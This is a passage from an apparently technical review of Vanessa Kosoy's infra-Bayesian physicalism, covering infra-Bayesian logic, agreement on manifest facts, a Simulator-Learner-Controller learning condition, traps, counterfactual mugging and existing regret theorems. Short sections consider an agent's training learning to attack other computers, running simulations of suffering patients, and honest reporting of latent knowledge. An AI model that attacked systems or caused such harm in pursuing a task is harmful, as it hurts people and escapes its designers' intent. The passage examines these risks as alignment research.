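These are reasonable complaints about a theory of agents, but Garrabrant and colleagues set out to describe good reasoning about mathematics, and they proved a good deal about it. IBP's worst-case guarantee is a different kind of result. It limits the agent's loss under a hypothesis that contains the truth, but not the time the agent needs to find such a hypothesis. According to the overview, logical induction might still have a role in the larger programme.

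### A logic whose statements are beliefs

Another approach is to express beliefs about computations in a dedicated language, infra-Bayesian logic, which Kosoy proposed. It represents a statement about a digit as an ultracontribution, where ordinary logic would use the set of digits for which the statement is true. "The digit is odd" becomes total uncertainty over 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the language can also express "the digit is odd with probability at least 0.8". One statement implies another if its ultracontribution is a subset of the other's, and joining two statements with "and" gives the intersection of their ultracontributions.

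The statements "odd with probability at least 0.8" and "even" conflict, but combining them leaves contributions with a total mass of up to 0.2 on the even digits. In ordinary logic, the combination would simply be false. A belief combines with a supposition about the agent's policy in the same way as these two statements.

A formal language also provides a measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest sentence that expresses a belief, so it could lead to a simplicity prior without oracle machines. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions hints that the simplest form of the logic, which only combines whole statements, might take less computation than its classical counterpart, though this is unclear.

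The higher-order version of infra-Bayesian logic, which can express statements about properties as well as things, would suit hypotheses about agents best, but nobody has yet fully defined what its sentences mean. *infra bayesian logic*, a post from the SERI MATS training programme for alignment researchers, tried several mathematical settings to repair known faults, such as certain maps that fail to be continuous, and found none that worked. A first-order version, limited to statements about things, has a complete definition but seems less natural for the purpose. Infra-Bayesian logic is still a plan for a language and cannot yet replace the two-oracle prior, which is itself only a sketch.

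### Whether manifest facts are objective

The bridge transform treats assumed facts as manifest, which raises the worry that manifest facts are only one agent's opinion. Suppose that Alice has computed the distant digit of π and found that it is 7, while Bob knows nothing about her or the digit. Alice's hypothesis gives α = {7}, while Bob's allows a set α containing all ten digits. The framework therefore appears to describe the same universe differently for each of them.

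Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent's knowledge is itself part of the physical world, which Bob has overlooked. Alice's notebook has a 7 in it. Once Bob learns that a competent person has computed the digit and written it down, his hypothesis links the notebook to the program. He then expects that, for each possible digit y, α = {y} if the digit is y. Bob still doesn't know the digit, but he agrees with Alice that the world determines it. People who know different amounts of mathematics can therefore agree on whether a fact is manifest.

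The choice of transform affects how serious their original disagreement was. With the liberal transform, Bob never denied that the program runs, since that transform always leaves the possibility open. His view was vaguer than Alice's but did not contradict it. With the conservative transform, if Bob had left Alice out of his physics, he would have been wrongly certain that the program does not run. There can still be an objective fact about which programs run, but an agent's own answer can then be false as well as incomplete.

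The reply also requires both agents to consider the same programs. An earlier example showed that whether a lamp reveals one program's output can depend on whether the agent also models a second program. If Alice and Bob choose different sets R, they may disagree even with identical physics and no missing evidence. A theorem that physicalist agents must agree would need a common Γ, or a proof that enlarging Γ eventually stops changing the answer.

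Agreement matters for alignment because losses in IBP depend on pairs (y, α), so an AI with exactly its user's loss function could still judge an outcome differently if the two disagreed about which facts are manifest. On AXRP, Kosoy connected this with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report honestly what it knows. Two agents with different senses describe the world in different terms, so it is unclear what an honest report from one to the other would mean. She suggested that facts about which programs run, and with what outputs, could provide a shared subject matter. Honesty would then have a definite meaning, provided that the AI and its user agreed about what is manifest.

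## Saying what it would mean for the agent to learn

An IBP agent chooses its whole policy in advance, using a prior that it never revises, so it isn't obvious what learning would mean for it. In learning theory, an agent's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best policy for its true environment. A class of hypotheses is learnable if a single algorithm's regret per step approaches zero whichever hypothesis in the class is true. An agent has learned a fact, in this sense, once it behaves as well as if it had always known it. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues that good average performance under a prior can't replace such a guarantee, because we observe a single universe, and a policy can do well on average over many universes and badly in ours.

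### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Learnability is easy to get if no mistake has lasting effects. Suppose an agent has a finite list of hypotheses and acts in separate episodes, with nothing in its environment carrying over from one to the next. It can work out the best policy for each hypothesis, try each of these policies for an episode, and gradually favour the ones that do well. Kosoy has pointed out that a standard algorithm of this kind is enough even when the hypotheses contain Knightian uncertainty.

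The physical world, however, has traps, situations that an agent can enter but never leave. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, A and B. In one environment, door A leads to a loss of 0 on every later day and door B to a loss of 1. In another, the losses are swapped. An agent that opens A with probability p has an average daily loss of 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second, so its loss is at least ½ in one of them, however long it lives. An agent that knew its environment would lose nothing. No algorithm's regret therefore shrinks to zero in both environments, because the agent has to choose a door before it can learn which environment it is in.

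Stepping off a cliff is a trap of this kind. Other agents create traps too, because they remember what an agent does to them, and the agent usually can't erase the memory.

An agent can still plan when there are traps. If it gives the first environment a probability of 0.7, it should open A, with an expected loss of 0.3, and nobody with the same information could do better. But this plan has no guarantee in the environment where B is the right door. With traps, even approximating the best plan is also NP-hard (no known method solves every such problem efficiently), and this is true for a small number of hypotheses that involve no chance.

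### Learning mathematics instead of physics

Kosoy responds by changing what the agent has to learn. Her notes on this, written after the 2021 post, give definitions and reasons but no proofs. The agent learns facts about computable mathematics by running programs, and it plans using a fixed prior about physics. A wrong guess about a program's output does no lasting harm, because the agent can run the program and correct itself. So if we ignore the side effects of running programs, this kind of learning has no traps. Kosoy expects it to succeed in the limit of ample computing power.

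Working out how well a plan does under a physical theory is itself a computation, so an agent that has learned enough mathematics can come close to the best plan for its prior, including how to respond to whatever it observes.

Suppose a machine has run a long program r and then set a permanent trap behind door A if the output was 1, or behind door B if it was 0. Independently, with probability 0.1, there is a trap behind both doors. Opening a door with a trap behind it gives a loss of 1. An agent that runs r opens the right door and has an expected loss of 0.1, while an agent that tosses a coin has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The remaining 0.1 comes from physics, and calculation can't remove it. An agent with zero regret in Kosoy's sense can still walk into a trap, and if its prior about physics is bad, learning mathematics won't fix it.

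### Simulator, Learner and Controller

The agent in Kosoy's notes has three modules:

- The Simulator is a universal computer that runs computational experiments. It takes commands to start or stop programs and returns their results.
- The Learner is the machine-learning part, and the definition of learning applies to its algorithm. It sends commands to the Simulator and writes a program for the Controller.
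- The Controller is a universal computer connected to the outside world. It receives observations and produces actions.

In the training phase, the Learner works with the Simulator for τ steps, and the agent receives no outside observations. Kosoy calls τ the computational time. In the deployment phase, the Controller runs the program the Learner has written. In the two-door example, the Learner has the Simulator run r, reads the output, and writes a program that opens the right door.

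Kosoy assumes that the Simulator can run any computation, and that each computation that halts runs fast once τ is large enough. She does not spell out what this requires of the Simulator's code or of the hypotheses. The Learner obtains its own source code by quining and may choose at random, with rational probabilities so that a program can compute them. The duration τ could also stand for some other measure of computing resources, and the Controller's resources could grow with it.

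The Learner's hypotheses form a class H of beliefs Ψ about the outputs of programs. The prior about physics is a single rule ξ, which must be coherent with every Ψ in H in the sense of the previous section. The two-oracle prior is one candidate for ξ.

### Which universes are consistent with a policy

A policy π gives the Learner's next move, possibly a random one, after every possible record of its training. A metapolicy μ gives a policy μ(τ) for every training time τ. To judge what the Learner should do with training time τ, Kosoy holds its behaviour at shorter times fixed and varies the rest. A computational universe y is consistent with π at time τ if it meets two conditions:

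1. For every training time shorter than τ, the Learner's code in y does exactly what μ prescribes.
2. For training time τ, the three modules together respond to every outside history with the same action probabilities as if the Learner followed π.

The second condition does not constrain the Learner's individual commands. Two policies that run different experiments but produce the same outward behaviour are consistent with the same universes, so they have the same loss, which is how the definition ignores side effects.

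The condition also applies to the Learner only when it runs as part of the whole machine. If somebody runs the Learner's code with a fake Simulator that returns false results, the agent does not take responsibility for what that copy does. Like the fair counterfactual of 2021, the definition protects learning by letting the agent trust its sources. As a result, the agent has no reason to plan for an attacker who replaces the Simulator. Kosoy extends the same trust to the Controller. Learning does not need this, but without it the agent's actions and observations would lose their connection to the outside world.

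Let l(τ, α) be a loss between 0 and 1, which may change with training time τ. Loss(π, τ) is the worst-case expectation of l under Ψ and ξ when the agent supposes that y is consistent with π. Unlike the losses used in 2021, l does not depend on y. If it did, the choice of policy could matter even in a world where the agent did not exist.

### Why the Learner needs chance

Suppose the agent wants to know the average output of a million programs and has time to run a thousand. Its belief specifies that each output is 0 or 1 and that the average is 0.3, but not which programs output 1. If the agent always runs the first thousand, the worst case consistent with this belief is that they all output 0, which makes the sample useless. Kosoy calls the imaginary adversary who picks the worst case Murphy, and Murphy can exploit any fixed choice of sample. If the agent picks a thousand programs at random,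 the sample average will be within 0.06 of the true average more than 9,999 times in 10,000, whichever programs output 1.

A random sample still misleads the Learner occasionally, so learning is possible only if very improbable failures don't matter. With a single copy of the agent, they hardly matter. But suppose a thousand copies exist, each independently programs its Controller wrongly with probability 0.01, and one wrong Controller is enough to cause a disaster. The probability of disaster is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent.

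Kosoy therefore scores a metapolicy more generously than by its actual loss:

Score(μ, τ) = min over π of [Loss(π, τ) + d(π, μ(τ))].

Here d is the total variation distance between two policies, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event in training, whatever the Simulator returns. A Learner may use the loss of any nearby policy if it adds the distance to that loss.

For example, suppose π has a loss of 0.2, and the Learner follows π except for a 0.0001 chance of a wrong command at each of 100 steps. The chance of at least one wrong command is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, just under 0.01, so the Learner's score is at most 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.21. This bound holds even if a thousand copies exist, any departure from π causes a disaster, and the actual loss is close to 1.

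The allowance makes almost no difference when there is one copy of the agent and its loss is an average over its own random choices. Changing the policy by a distance of 0.01 then changes the expected loss by at most 0.01, so scoring the agent by the loss of a neighbouring policy barely helps it. The allowance matters only when the loss is more sensitive than that to the agent's probabilities, and then a good score no longer means a low loss. This is a drawback for a designer who plans to run a thousand copies and wants to avoid the disaster.

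The same question arises when a predictor acts on the probabilities with which the agent chooses, as in Newcomb's problem. Kosoy suspects that if the predictor's response changes at most in proportion to those probabilities, without jumps, the agent's behaviour will converge over many repetitions to what functional decision theory recommends. In that theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of a program that may also run elsewhere.

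### The bound that has to vanish

The learning condition compares the metapolicy's total score with the best that an agent could do if it knew Ψ to be true. For every Ψ in H and every N,

Σ Score(μ, τ) ≤ Σ [min over π of Loss(π, τ) + W(τ) ε(Ψ, N)],

where both sums run over the training times below N. The quantity ε(Ψ, N) is the regret bound, and it has to shrink to zero as N grows. The same μ has to satisfy the inequality for every Ψ, which makes this a condition on learning. An agent that knew Ψ in advance could satisfy it trivially.

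In the example of the two doors, H contains the belief that r outputs 0 and the belief that it outputs 1, and both leave the Learner's own behaviour open. Suppose the Simulator needs 40 steps to run r. With less training time, the Learner tosses a coin and has a loss of 0.55, compared with 0.1 for the best policy, but with more it has no excess loss. If the agent certainly exists and its behaviour at one training time does not affect what happens at another, the total excess loss is 40 × 0.45 = 18. The condition therefore holds with ε = 18/N, which is 0.018 for N = 1,000 and 0.00018 for N = 100,000.

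The weight W(τ) is the upper probability that the world contains a copy of the agent that has followed μ up to time τ. Formally, it is the upper probability of the sets α that rule out at least one policy, because if no such copy exists, nothing in the world depends on what the agent does next. Suppose the agent exists with probability 0.001 under some Ψ. Its policy can then change its expected loss by at most 0.001, so without the weight even an agent that never learned anything would satisfy a bound of ε = 0.001. With the weight, the permitted excess falls to 0.001 × ε, so the agent has to do well in the cases where it exists. Kosoy notes that the definition would work without the weight but would require less.

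W(τ) can be small only if the agent can become fairly sure that its own code does not run. With a belief that comes from the 2021 transform, the agent can never become fairly sure of this, so W(τ) is always 1 and the factor has no effect.

Kosoy leaves the form of ε open. She expects it to grow with the length of Ψ's description and with how long the computations most useful for testing Ψ would take, according to Ψ itself. Length alone would not be enough, because a belief can be short to describe and still take a very long search to find, as in the password example.

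### What the definition does not count

Running programs uses electricity and may do harm directly. Suppose the Learner runs a detailed simulation of a patient in pain to find out how the patient would react to a drug. Even if l gives such computations a high loss, the learning condition doesn't distinguish this Learner from one that reaches the same treatment by a rough estimate. The conservative transform gave an agent a reason to prefer the estimate, but the learning condition removes that reason for everything that happens inside the Simulator. Kosoy justifies this by arguing that learning needs unlimited experiments, and that an agent weighing the harm of each one usually could not run them.

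She also considers the risk that something dangerous emerges inside the training process. She thinks it is unlikely to learn how to attack other computers, because the agent has no outside observations during training. In deployment, any danger would come from the program that the Controller runs, which the loss takes into account. The agent might also make itself safer if its designers included self-modification among its actions, though this would probably need a carefully shaped prior.

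These replies answer the worry about attacks better than the worry about simulated suffering, which needs no contact with the outside world. The argument about attacks is also weak because the Learner has to simulate universes that are likely under ξ to plan against it, and a detailed simulation of such a universe might contain computers much like the real ones.

As a further simplification, Kosoy judges the agent's behaviour at each training time separately, or myopically, so that she doesn't have to deal with traps in computational time. If what the agent does at one training time affects the world at longer ones, an agent that ruins everything early can still satisfy the condition. Suppose that after 10 steps of training the agent opens the wrong door, and that from then on every policy has a loss of 1. The agent's regret at each later time is zero, because no available policy does better.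 The definition limits what the agent loses through ignorance at each training time, given everything it has already done, but not the damage from its early mistakes.

### Fair problems

Both ignoring side effects and forgiving small probabilities depart from priorism, or updatelessness, which means choosing a policy by the prior alone. Kosoy accepts this and defends it with an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory. Responding to the objection that some decision problems reward irrational agents, Yudkowsky argued that a problem is fair only if its outcome depends on what the agent decides and not on how it decides. On this view, we should not judge an agent by the side effects of its thinking or by the exact probabilities behind its choices.

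Calling the problem unfair works as a defence when a predictor fines anyone who thinks in a particular way. It works less well for the simulated patient, whose pain isn't a penalty on the agent's style of reasoning. Somebody who cares about the patient wants the agent to avoid causing the pain, whether or not the problem is fair.

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a difficulty with following the prior alone. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. By the prior, a policy of paying gains 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays. In Demski's version, Omega returns every week with the same offer, based on the same coin toss. The prior still gives each side a probability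 of one half, so the agent pays each time. After a year it has paid $5,200, even though it has known all along that the coin landed tails.

Kosoy says that an agent that satisfies her learning condition would stop paying when the coin is a mathematical fact that Omega reuses indefinitely as computational time goes on. It would pay if Omega used a new coin each time, or changed coins every few rounds. The cases differ because, if H contains the belief that the reused coin is tails, paying forever has the same excess loss in every round under that belief, so the average never shrinks. Kosoy thinks this arguably resolves a tension between priorism and learning that Demski pointed out. She has not yet given a precise criterion for when a coin counts as new, or for when the agent's behaviour converges to the updateless choice.

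### Learning that a program runs

Although the 2025 revision dropped the monotonicity principle, Kosoy thinks it is still informative about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't, because the program could be running somewhere the agent will never look.

This limits the guarantees available to an agent that wants a program not to run. Suppose the agent has a loss of 0.7 if the program runs anywhere, plus 0.3 if the agent turns down an offer that would make the program run. The table gives the agent's total loss in two worlds that look the same to it.

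| | Program runs nowhere else | Program already runs out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the offer | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Turn it down | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Accepting the offer has a regret of 0.4 in one world, and rejecting it has a regret of 0.3 in the other. Even the best random mixture, which accepts with probability 3/7, has a regret of about 0.17 in both. More observation does not help, because everything the agent can see is the same in both worlds. In Kosoy's three-module design, the agent plans using the probabilities that the prior ξ assigns to the two worlds, and does not try to learn which one it is in.

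Mathematics has a similar asymmetry, because no finite run can show that a program never halts. Kosoy therefore does not require the agent to learn anything about such programs. If a hypothesis specifies an output for one of them and a time limit for producing it, the Learner can refute the hypothesis by waiting until the limit passes. If it specifies an output but no time limit, its learning cost is infinite and the regret bound does not apply to it.

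### Which theorems exist

Most of the theorems about learning concern agents that are not physicalists. In the year after the 2021 post, Kosoy worked mainly on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian bandits, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with uncertain losses, and she reported little progress on IBP's open problems. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves upper and lower bounds on regret in a much more general setting, where each hypothesis can leave part of the environment's behaviour open. There is a gap between the bounds, but they are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows as a power of time with an exponent below 1. The paper improves on earlier bounds for two special cases, linear bandits and reinforcement learning with a small set of states, but it doesn't cover how much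 computation the agent needs.

These theorems apply to an IBP agent only when its hypotheses are translations of Cartesian environments, because it and a Cartesian agent then have the same losses. The closest result to the idea of learning with a simulator is also outside the framework. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) proves error bounds for prediction but not for action.

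Nobody has proved the central theorem, that some metapolicy satisfies the learning condition for a rich class of beliefs, beyond toy cases such as the two doors. Nobody has derived a formula for ε either. A proof would first need a precise statement of the assumptions about the Simulator. It would also have to build on the profinite field spaces that Kosoy has so far only proposed, because a Simulator that can run any computation requires infinitely many programs.
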